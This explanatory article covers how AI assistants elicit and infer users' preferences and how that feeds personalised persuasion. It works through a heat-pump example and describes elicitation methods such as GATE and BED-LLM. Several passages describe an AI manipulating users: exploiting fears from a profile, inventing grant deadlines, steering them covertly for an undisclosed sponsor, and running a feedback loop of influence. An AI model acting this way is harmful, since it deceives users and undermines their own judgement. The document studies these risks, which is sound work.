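# How AI systems elicit people's preferences and beliefs, and what this adds to their power to influence them

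## What elicitation, inference and personalised influence are

Elicitation means drawing out what a person prefers, believes or is disposed to do by asking questions or presenting cases. Doctors, market researchers and survey interviewers have long done this, and conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do it too. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The assistants ask what a user wants, draw conclusions from the reply, and often keep both the reply and the conclusions for later conversations.

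An assistant can use what it learns this way to give help that suits the person better. The same knowledge can help a developer, an advertiser or a political campaign influence that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours models that learn from individuals, concedes that a model that understands someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities could craft content to exploit them.

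Suppose a homeowner with an ageing gas boiler asks an assistant whether to replace it with a heat pump, an electric device that draws heat from the air or ground outside. The right answer depends on both the house and the homeowner.

### Preferences, beliefs and dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. The homeowner might rank lower bills above a quieter machine. No fact about heat pumps makes that ranking true or false, so the assistant can only test its picture of her ranking against her own judgements. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of test. After the questioning ends, the person and the model separately judge cases that the conversation did not include, and the researchers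 measure how closely their judgements agree.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices, without reference to their minds. Economists have largely not followed him, and the homeowner's case suggests one reason to be cautious about his definition. If her boiler breaks down in January, she may buy whatever an installer can fit that week, and the purchase will reveal little about what she would have preferred.

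A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that heat pumps cannot warm old houses. Only she can confirm that the assistant has understood her belief, but whether it is true depends on how heat pumps perform in old houses. An assistant that mistakes this belief for a preference will work around it when it should correct it.

A disposition is a lasting tendency that shapes how someone responds, such as a personality trait or a wariness of anything new. One remark is poor evidence of a disposition, because dispositions appear across many situations, so psychologists use long questionnaires to measure them. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) compared a chatbot's guesses about participants' personalities with the participants' own answers to 60 questions on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion,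 agreeableness and neuroticism.

Persuasion research mostly measures attitudes, meaning how favourably a person views something or how much they agree with a statement. An attitude such as support for heat pump subsidies usually mixes beliefs with preferences, so researchers cannot tell from a change in the attitude which of the two changed.

### From a question to an effect

The assistant first decides whether to ask anything and, if so, what. Its elicitation policy is the rule it uses to choose the next question, given the answers so far. Li and colleagues judge a policy by how much time and effort it requires from the person and how closely the resulting model's choices match the person's own. Some systems score candidate questions by expected information gain, which is how much a question should reduce uncertainty on average. A policy fails when it asks about the wrong thing, for example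 by asking five questions about loft insulation and never uncovering the person's plan to sell the house next year.

Her answer can be honest and still mislead. People lack perfect introspection, as Li and colleagues point out, and they struggle to put preferences into words or to foresee awkward cases. Sometimes there is no settled preference to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in a ranking that reflection would close in exactly one way from gaps that it could close in several ways or not at all. Perhaps she has never weighed a week of building work against years of lower emissions, and could decide either way. Asking her then helps to create the preference that the question seems to uncover, and the wording may affect which preference she forms.

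The assistant uses her answer to draw an inference, a conclusion about her that she did not state. She mentions that the boiler failed twice last winter and that she has a newborn, and she asks about price three times. The assistant may infer that money is tight and that she dreads a cold house. It may be wrong about the money. Perhaps she keeps asking because a brother who will share the cost prompts her to. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on social robots, treats such misrepresentation of a user as a separate problem from manipulation, which concerns how a system uses its picture of the user and can occur even when that picture is accurate.

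A profile is the stored set of stated and inferred facts about one person. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and fit their replies to it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), some of this information comes from memory of earlier sessions and some from settings pages where users describe themselves. Experiments use more explicit profiles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the simplest profile held a participant's starting attitude and their stated reasons for it. Fuller versions added details such as age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

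Profiles become outdated, and a guess stored in one for months can come to look like something the person said. *Responsible Personalisation* describes how a profile can also confirm itself. Personalised output changes what the user does, the system records the behaviour, and the record reinforces the assumption behind the output. If the assistant has marked the homeowner as short of money, it shows her cheap units. She then asks about cheap units, which makes the profile appear correct.

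The assistant then writes its message. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes between adapting the style, or manner of speaking, to someone's personality and adapting the context, or the framing and emphasis of the arguments, to their background and values. The assistant might use a brisker tone with the homeowner, or compare the heat pump to a refrigerator because she repairs refrigerators for a living. Either change can be ineffective. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Teeny and Matz, who argue that fitting a message to a demographic trait should make it no more effective with someone who attaches no psychological importance to that trait.

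The message may then change what she thinks, what she does, both or neither. She may come to like heat pumps but still buy a boiler because it can be installed sooner. Yazan and colleagues therefore measure persuasion (a change in attitude) separately from reliance (following the advice in a decision).

### Tailoring and responsiveness

Tailoring is choosing a message for one person based on a profile of them, as when the assistant opens with the newborn the homeowner mentioned in March. Responsiveness is adapting to what a person says within the conversation, with or without a profile. If the homeowner objects that her radiators are small and the assistant answers about radiators, it is being responsive, as any competent salesman would be even if he had just met her.

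Ordinary chats combine personalisation with back-and-forth conversation, so a chat that felt personal and changed someone's mind is weak evidence that the profile caused the change. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects. Some participants read a single generic message, others read a single message that drew on their earlier survey answers, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model.

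### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes a person's belief, attitude or choice through communication the person can examine. Manipulation influences a person by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Personalised influence is persuasion or manipulation that uses knowledge of the particular person.

The assistant knows that the homeowner dreads a cold house, so it could tell her how much heat the proposed unit delivers on the coldest night of the year and suggest that an independent engineer check the figure. It could also invent a grant deadline or bring up the baby whenever she hesitates, and either approach would need only one line from her profile.

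Researchers define manipulation differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for all influence and treat manipulation as the harmful part, in which the influencer deliberately circumvents the target's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which depends on sound reasons and transparent goals. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the system hides from the user. By that definition, an assistant that earns an undisclosed commission on one brand of heat pump could be manipulating a homeowner even if every argument it gave her were sound. Many companies have already begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or deploy AI sales agents, according to the *International AI Safety Report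 2026* (2026).

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they are in plain view. The definition still has a clear appeal for software, because users seldom see how a system chose its words. Choosing which accurate facts to present can also be manipulative. Everything the assistant tells the homeowner about cold nights and infants might be true, but it might have picked those facts only because it predicted from her profile that they would frighten her.

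The dispute limits what experiments can show. A shift in belief looks the same whether a good argument or a false deadline produced it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", and separately count the manipulative cues in the model's messages. They regard an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm, whether or not it succeeds.

### How researchers measure accuracy and influence

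Much of the evidence on influence comes from randomised comparisons. Researchers assign participants to treatments at random, so that the groups differ only by chance beforehand, and then compare the groups' average outcomes. How to interpret the result depends on what the comparison group received. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the measured effect is what the conversation adds to reading such cards. Testing whether a profile matters requires a group that talks to the same assistant without a profile. Yazan and colleagues recount a series of political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers added a group that did not receive it.

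Researchers usually measure influence as a change in percentage points on an attitude scale. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the study. If homeowners who chat with an assistant move from 40 to 52 on average, and a control group moves from 40 to 43, the effect is 9 points. This is an average, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way.

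For personality, researchers compare the model's estimates with people's own questionnaire scores and report the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the estimates have no linear relationship to the scores, and at 1 the two fit a rising straight line exactly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the scores that a linear relationship with the estimates accounts for. Peters and colleagues obtained an average r of about 0.44 when their chatbot deliberately sought personality information, which corresponds to roughly a fifth of the variation. Uniform error doesn't affect r, so the figure doesn't reflect the chatbot's tendency in that study to underestimate people's traits across the board. The questionnaire scores are also self-reported, and people may describe themselves too favourably.

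Predictions of survey answers need a different benchmark, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. The answers matched 79.5% of the time, because some participants had changed their minds and others were unsure to begin with. Normalised accuracy is a model's raw accuracy divided by this rate, so a model that predicts 70% of the answers has a normalised accuracy of about 88%. Raw and normalised accuracy are easy to confuse. The 85% figure from an earlier version of this study is normalised, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains.

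A high score can come from knowing what most people answer, without knowing anything about the individual. In the data that Park and colleagues collected, guessing the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time, or about 75% once normalised.

### From survey interviews to targeted advertisements

Social scientists developed the two basic ways of questioning people long before they were used in software. A structured survey fixes the wording and the possible answers, so that researchers can compare thousands of respondents. A semi-structured interview starts from set prompts and lets the interviewer follow up on whatever the respondent seems to find important. It captures more about the individual, but for a long time it required a trained interviewer.

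ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT between 1964 and 1967, was the first well-known program to draw people out in conversation. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and reusing their words in its replies. By many accounts, users thought it understood them, although it did not. ELIZA showed that a machine could keep people talking about themselves even if it could do little with what they said.

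*A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* refers to researchers who had noted a decade earlier that software could elicit information from patients and tailor educational material to it. People often used "targeted" and "tailored" interchangeably, but writers in health education proposed using "targeted" for messages directed at a subgroup and "tailored" for messages fitted to an individual.

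Meanwhile, people argued for decades about whether advertising was ethical and how much power it had. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation contrasts his view with those of Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its influence.

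Social media then made it practical to show different people different advertisements, a method known as microtargeting. Psychological targeting applies it to traits, with one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested iPhone advertisements of this kind and AI-written political messages that matched readers' ideology. Some researchers dispute the method's assumption that different people respond differently to the same message. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the method was also limited because profiling individuals and writing for each of them was laborious, and an advertisement could not hold a conversation. Language models ease all of these constraints, and they have also taken over some of the interviewer's work. Park and colleagues built an AI voice interviewer that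 questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, composing its follow-up questions as they spoke.

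## Three views of what elicitation leads to

Software can now do much of an interviewer's work cheaply, and researchers disagree about what will follow. Those who study preference elicitation mostly want systems to ask more, because otherwise the systems have to guess what people want. Others fear that a system that questions people, remembers their answers and adapts to them will gain more power over them than any advertiser has had. A third group, citing large persuasion experiments, doubts that knowing about people adds much to a system's power to influence them.

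### The case for asking more

An assistant that has never asked the homeowner anything relies on its training to decide how to answer her. Developers typically pay annotators to pick the better of two replies, then adjust the model to produce the kind of reply they favour. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper by Cristina Gârbacea of the University of Chicago, objects that this method treats disagreement among annotators as noise. If 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, training pushes the model towards directness, and people who want the caveats get a worse assistant.

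These losses compound across preferences. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on directness, on length and on formality, and that the three preferences are independent. A model that matches the majority preference on each will suit only about 22% of users on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Averaging can do even worse, because when people's preferences form separate clusters, the average may fall between them and match nobody. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size.

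She also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet every one of a short list of reasonable conditions. She admits that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns rankings and this kind of training optimises a numerical score. Even so, anyone who averages people's preferences has chosen whose preferences count. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) calls the present arrangement a "tyranny of the crowdworker", made worse by poor documentation of who the annotators are. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that central objectives risk imposing the values of a model's creators on everyone who uses it.

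Users can leave out important details when they say what they want. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who says he enjoys tennis articles, which could mean that he follows the professional circuit or that he wants to improve his serve. One of their participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Complete instructions would have to anticipate every such case, and Li and colleagues want the model to share that work through "generative active task elicitation", in which the model generates the questions.

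Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe the difficulty as a new version of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. Economists usually worry that the agent has its own interests. Here, even a loyal agent can do the wrong thing because the principal has trouble putting her wishes into words. Ellis and Huang favour learning from people's choices, which is still elicitation when the system presents the options but relies less on what people say about themselves.

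A question also helps only if the person has an answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs before she can form a preference about them, using terms from information economics. For a search feature such as price, the homeowner already knows her budget, so the assistant can ask a clarifying question. For an experience feature such as noise, she may not know how much she would tolerate until she hears a few units running, so the assistant offers examples. For a credence feature such as the refrigerant, she can't have a view until someone explains why it matters, so the assistant gives a technical explanation.

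In the paper's notation, *F* is the full set of features and *Sₜ* is the subset over which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. Earlier work mostly assumes that *Sₜ* equals *F* from the start. Such a user can answer any question about her preferences, so the best strategy is to ask her many questions. If *Sₜ* starts small, the assistant has to teach her about the features as well as ask questions. The homeowner also needs to have formed preferences about enough features by the end, or she may not recognise the right heat pump when the assistant recommends it.

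The model leaves out the possibility that an explanation changes what a user prefers, which matters for the rest of the dispute. It gives every simulated user a target item at the start and defines her preferred value for each feature as that item's value, so an explanation can only reveal preferences she already has. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a looser process, in which people facing a new situation reflect and turn latent values into concrete preferences. If that is how it works, whoever shaped the assistant's account of refrigerants has some influence over what the homeowner comes to prefer.

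An assistant can ask more without asking constantly. *Vision* (2026) proposes that the information an assistant lacks should determine what it asks and whether it asks at all. An assistant relying on what most people like might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it already knows that, it might ask whether she is working on the screen right now. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, the assistant should wait. Users could also set an "asking budget" to limit interruptions.

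People served worst by systems designed for the average user stand to gain the most from elicitation. Li and colleagues mention people with rare preferences, and people who have little time to write instructions or find it physically hard to type them.

### The case that conversation gives leverage

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) starts from a point familiar to salespeople, that talking to a customer, earning her trust and finding out what is holding her back works better than handing her a brochure. Its main subject is eyewear that blends computer-generated sights and sounds into the wearer's surroundings, but most of its argument applies to any assistant that can hold a conversation.

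Rosenberg explains the danger by comparing the AI system to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it at a target. In his comparison, a person takes the place of the house, and a sponsor's objective takes the place of the target temperature. The system tries to influence her, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg calls this loop the "AI Manipulation Problem".

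In a text conversation, the person's replies serve as the thermometer. If the homeowner's assistant were working for a heat pump manufacturer, asking what worried her most about switching would be considerate, but it would also be a way to measure her concerns. A television advertisement for the same pump stays the same however she reacts.

Rosenberg lists seven ways such a conversation is lopsided, several of which concern knowledge. The agent may have data on a person's age, interests, politics and past reactions, while she knows nothing about the agent. If it has a face or a voice, she will draw conclusions from them even though they are a façade. It may read her mood from her words, tone and expression, while any feeling it displays is fabricated. It can also produce more facts than she could check, and choose the ones that support its argument.

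A platform also has the advantage of continuity, because it can record which tactics worked on her and use them in the next conversation. She might believe she has dealt with a shop assistant, a waiter and a fitness trainer, when one system played all three and learned from each. She would have no stable counterpart whose habits she could learn, the way a regular customer learns a dealer's.

Developers could also teach agents strategy by training them in sales, negotiation, game theory and the biases of human judgement. Rosenberg points to DeepNash, a system that the AI company DeepMind developed in 2022, which learned to bluff human players of the board game Stratego and to sacrifice pieces in order to win later. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than their users, and worries that people will defer to an assistant that is usually right and stop thinking critically about what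 it tells them.

Rosenberg overstates how new some of this is. A good car salesman also knows more about cars than the buyer does, has practised negotiating and can look up what she bought last time. The bigger change is in scale and memory, because one system could hold millions of these conversations and apply what it learned from all of them. Even with a feedback loop, a system may have little influence on people if its means of persuasion are weak.

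In "Beware the Intention Economy" (*Harvard Data Science Review*, December 2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge consider who would pay for such a system. Online companies have long sold people's attention. Advertisers can buy it immediately through an automated auction or in advance, for example by booking a billboard for next month. Chaudhary and Penn argue that language models would also let advertisers bid on what a person might do later. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) quotes their example, in which an assistant recalls its user's passing mention of feeling overworked and offers to book the film ticket they had talked about. A company selling tickets could have paid for the assistant to bring up the film at that moment.

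The argument depends on conversation revealing more about people than their browsing history does. In a University of Cambridge account of the article, Chaudhary says that what people say, how they say it and what a system can infer in real time are far more intimate than records of online activity. He expects persistent intentions to be the most profitable. The homeowner's plan to replace her boiler could last for months, and an assistant could mention a particular installer whenever she seemed receptive. Chaudhary and Penn also think such systems could influence people earlier, while they are forming their aims, and so affect what they "want to want".

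Chaudhary and Penn cite several signs that the industry is moving toward an intention economy, including a 2023 request from OpenAI for data that expresses human intention, a Shopify product director's remark about using chatbots to get at the user's intent, and Apple's tools for predicting what a user will do next. This evidence is weak, because helping people requires working out what they intend, so a company with no interest in selling intentions would want the same things. Chaudhary and Penn called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality", and Penn says these developments are not necessarily bad. Third parties already pay for sponsored content in AI chats, but this falls short of a market in people's plans.

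Conversable Economist is only partly persuaded that any of this is new, and notes that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. Others have made the claim sound firmer than it is. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, says the Cambridge researchers found that AI can accurately predict a user's intentions after a few interactions, but Chaudhary and Penn's article draws on executives' statements and technical literature to argue about where a market could go. The commentary's own concern is that chat records held abroad could give a hostile government insight into the attitudes of a whole population.

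### The case that knowing the person adds little

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which draws on experiments with about 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues argue that models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant factual claims. Developers can strengthen this tendency through the instructions they give a model and through post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to produce text. They also argue that information about the individual contributes little in comparison.

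One explanation is that people respond to many of the same reasons. If lower running costs are a good reason for one homeowner to buy a heat pump, they are probably a good reason for her neighbour too, so a persuader who already has the strongest facts gains little by choosing different ones for each of them. An assistant may also not need a profile of the homeowner, since it can answer her objections as she raises them.

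Even if this view is right, there are other reasons to worry about AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that powerful organisations with private post-training techniques could gain an advantage in shaping public opinion. They also think people with modest computing resources could turn a small, freely available model into a strong persuader, and they warn that training a model to persuade may make it less truthful.

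The other half of the case concerns reach. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they question how many people would choose to sustain a demanding political discussion with a chatbot in ordinary life. They add that, according to influential theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, centres his argument on attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He considers persuasiveness the "easy" part, getting someone's attention harder, and changing a view they already hold harder still.

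The overall effect of AI persuasion depends on how many people it reaches. If a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one voter in fifty has it, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. This saving is modest given that the conversation itself costs almost nothing. Simon expects these bottlenecks to hold back good uses too, such as helping people quit smoking.

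The attention argument is strong for political campaigns but much weaker for assistants that people choose to consult. The homeowner started the conversation about her boiler, so nobody had to win her attention. Even in the political experiments, participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two and kept their fee.

Rosenberg imagines a system that doesn't need the person's cooperation. In this speculative scenario, a pair of smart glasses shows the wearer a simulated couple at the next table in a café, chatting about how much they like their new car, while the system monitors the wearer's face for signs of interest. An assistant that someone already asks about money, health and home repairs is a harder case for Simon to answer.

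### Where the views fit together

Some researchers hold several of these positions at once. Gârbacea wants models to learn from individuals, yet she warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards what suits its owner and then appears to be serving those people's wishes. She proposes limits on personalisation. A model could freely adapt its tone, length and technical level to the user, but it would need safeguards on sensitive or value-laden topics and would have to give everyone the same facts and safety information. *Personalisation within bounds* also proposes limits, set at the level of governments and organisations, within which models could adapt to individual users.

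She is less convincing when she answers people who would rather not build such systems. She argues that training on averaged preferences is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. A model trained this way may serve the homeowner badly and push her toward the majority's habits, but that doesn't mean it deceives her or exploits a weakness in how she decides. Calling this manipulation makes it harder to compare the risks of personal knowledge with the drawbacks of going without it.

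Rosenberg and Hackenburg also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Only three of Rosenberg's seven asymmetries depend on learning about the individual: the agent's familiarity with her, its reading of her emotions and its memory of what worked. The other four, superior information, strategic skill, intelligence and authority, would give it an advantage even over a stranger. His description of an agent that overwhelms people with facts they cannot check comes close to Hackenburg's account of how models persuade. Rosenberg could therefore be right about the danger even if he overstates how much of it comes from the profile.

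Knowing more about a person might also make an assistant much more helpful but barely more persuasive. An assistant that doesn't know the homeowner plans to sell next year may recommend the wrong heating system, but it may be able to improve her opinion of heat pumps in general just by knowing about heat pumps.

Even the loop that Rosenberg fears resembles what elicitation researchers recommend, since both involve asking, observing and adapting. He would ban real-time loops in which an agent works to optimise its persuasive effect, but an assistant could still keep asking the homeowner questions until its picture of her matched her own judgements. The ban would be difficult to apply because the two conversations could read almost identically.

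### Where they part

Evidence could settle most of the remaining disagreements, including how much a conversation can reveal about a person. Gârbacea and Li's argument depends on a person's answers being enough of an improvement on the average to justify the time they take. Rosenberg and Chaudhary's argument depends on systems also uncovering fears and half-formed plans. If questioning revealed little beyond what a system could guess from someone's age and job, both the potential benefit and the threat would be smaller.

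The effect of elicitation also depends on whether people notice its purpose. A homeowner who realises that a friendly question serves a sale can refuse to answer it, or give less weight to what the system says next. In his argument from continuity, Rosenberg assumes that she won't realise, because the system can return each time in a different guise.

Hackenburg and Simon contradict Rosenberg, Chaudhary and Penn on whether knowing about a person makes them easier to persuade. Testing this requires studies of purchases and advice as well as politics, because findings about political opinions may not apply to a worried customer.

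Elicitation may also change the preferences themselves. Saracay and colleagues count it as a success if the homeowner finishes with preferences she lacked at the start, while Chaudhary and Penn fear that companies will pay to decide which ones she acquires. Gârbacea raises the opposite possibility, that an assistant could suit her present tastes so well that she never encounters a reason to revise them. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only by following people over time.

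Finally, they differ over protections. Gârbacea's case depends on the risks being manageable through transparency, firm bounds and users' control over their own profiles. If those measures fail, asking people more will do them more harm than she allows for. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, limits on profiles could work as intended and still leave a model with most of its power to persuade.

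## How a model chooses what to ask

Gârbacea's hopes for elicitation and Rosenberg's fears about it both depend on models asking good questions. Language models often fail at this. They can write a sensible opening question, but *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they struggle to adapt later questions to the answers they have received. Researchers have tried to fix this with better prompts, calculations during the conversation, and training.

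### Prompting a model to ask questions

Li and colleagues tried prompts in 2023, in generative active task elicitation (GATE), their method of having the model write its own questions. They also turned their two tests of an elicitation policy, low effort for the person and a close match with her judgements, into a formula. Let *f* stand for the person's own judgements, *s* for everything she tells the system, and *f̂* for the model's predictions once it has read *s*. The best policy makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over users:

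α · C(*s*) + β · A(*f*, *f̂*)

C is the effort she puts into answering, which a researcher might measure by counting the words she types. A is the average gap between her judgements and the model's predictions. The weights α and β set how much each matters relative to the other. Someone spending thousands on a heating system might accept twenty questions for a slightly better recommendation, while someone looking for an article to read over lunch would not.

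GATE is designed to avoid the drawbacks of older methods. A person can label examples, marking articles she would or wouldn't read, but then she can't explain why. Active learning improves on this by choosing the next example based on her earlier labels, though it still draws from a fixed pool. She can also write a paragraph of instructions, which lets her say anything but requires her to think of everything herself. GATE lets her answer freely and uses each answer to decide what to ask next.

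Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question. In the first, the model invents an example for the person to judge, such as an article with a title and a short description. Yes-or-no questions are more abstract, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. Open-ended questions invite a longer reply, such as which hobbies the person has and what draws them to those hobbies. In each condition, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructed it to write the question that would reveal the most beyond what the conversation had already covered. They also told it to keep questions short and avoid jargon.

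The experiment had 388 participants and covered three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Between 19 and 31 people tried each method in each domain, for five minutes. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the person had said yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person had said yes and 0.2 if they had said no. The researchers repeated the calculation for every minute of the conversation, so that a method scored higher if GPT-4's estimates improved sooner.

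The questions improved predictions in all three domains, although for email addresses only the generated cases did statistically significantly better than asking nothing. GATE beat instructions that participants wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons on final accuracy, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable. They beat written instructions in every domain, but the bread groups were too small to rule out chance. Open-ended questions did particularly well for articles, where GATE also beat both ways of labelling examples.

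Most participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less demanding. The written instructions also left out more than their writers realised. In the article domain, people's average rating of how well they had covered their preferences fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. For the bread question, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written instructions than with no information, though this may have been noise.

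### Calculating what a question is worth

GATE relies on the model's judgment of which question is most informative. Expected information gain scores each question numerically instead. Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments, and it suits conversations because asking a question is like running an experiment whose result is the answer.

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely possibilities has two. The formula is

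H(θ) = −Σ *p*(θ) log₂ *p*(θ)

where θ (theta) is whatever the questioner wants to find out, and *p*(θ) is the probability it currently gives each possibility. The expected information gain of a question *x* is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after hearing the answer *y*:

EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · H(θ | *x*, *y*)

Suppose a homeowner is equally likely to be any of four types. Two types have large houses and need a powerful heat pump, and two have small houses and need a modest one. In each pair, one type worries about a cold house and the other worries about a big bill. An assistant that knows only this starts with two bits of uncertainty about which type a homeowner is.

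It could ask whether her house has more than three bedrooms. If both large-house types would say yes and both small-house types would say no, either answer leaves two equally likely types. That reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit.

It could ask instead whether she would pay extra for the most powerful model on the market. Suppose only the type with a large house and a dread of cold would say yes. There is a one-in-four chance that she says yes, which would tell the assistant her type. If she says no, three types remain, with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits. Although a yes would identify her type, it is too unlikely to make up for how little the assistant would learn from a no.

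If half the people of each type take milk in their tea, a model gains 0 bits of information about a person's type by asking whether she does. All four types remain equally likely whatever she answers.

The same gain comes out of a second version of the formula, which is usually easier for a language model to estimate:

EIG(*x*) = H(*y* | *x*) − Σ *p*(θ) · H(*y* | θ, *x*)

The first term measures how unpredictable her answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the assistant already knew her type. For the bedroom question, the terms are 1 and 0. For the milk question, both are 1, so they cancel.

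Several earlier methods for language models dropped the second term by assuming that θ fixes the answer. Choudhury and colleagues include active task disambiguation (Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) in this group. They describe it as sampling several possible meanings of an ambiguous request, weighting them equally, and looking for the question that divides them most evenly. This works when each meaning implies a definite answer, but it can go wrong when the answer depends on something else. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films, where the answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about films.

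The second term also lowers the score of questions that people answer unreliably. If one in ten homeowners of each type answered the bedroom question incorrectly, the gain from asking it would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53. The question about the most powerful model would then be better, provided people answered it reliably.

Entropy can also show whether asking is worthwhile. If everyone gave the same answers, a model could do well without asking anyone. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, participants' judgements of the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no judgement, so the judgements varied a lot from person to person.

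### The BED-LLM loop

BED-LLM, short for Bayesian experimental design with large language models, applies the formula during a conversation. Choudhury and colleagues tested it mainly on 20 Questions, the game in which a player identifies a hidden animal, person or object by asking yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the system works through the following steps:

1. The model lists hypotheses that might fit the conversation so far. In 20 Questions these are names, and the system aims for at least 15.
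2. The model checks every hypothesis against every earlier answer. The system discards any hypothesis that makes one of those answers too improbable, with a cut-off of 20%, and treats the survivors as equally likely.
3. The model proposes candidate questions, 15 at a time in 20 Questions.
4. For each candidate, the model estimates how likely each answer would be if each hypothesis were true. The system puts these probabilities into the second version of the formula.
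5. The system asks the question with the highest score, records the answer and starts again, keeping the hypotheses that still fit.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game in which the player already knows the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European might gain 0.80 bits, because the candidates split almost evenly and the answer is clear for most of them. Asking whether he was born in the nineteenth century gains nothing. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains about 0.01 bits, because the player couldn't predict the answer even if they knew who he was.

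The second step corrects for the model's overconfident guesses. When the researchers drew 200 separate guesses from a model partway through a game, a few famous people such as Vincent van Gogh accounted for most of them. In another game, GPT-4o mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that the person was male. The second step asks the model for a varied list in a single request, which reduces the repetition, and then discards guesses that contradict earlier answers. When the researchers used the model's raw guesses instead, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved with no special procedure.

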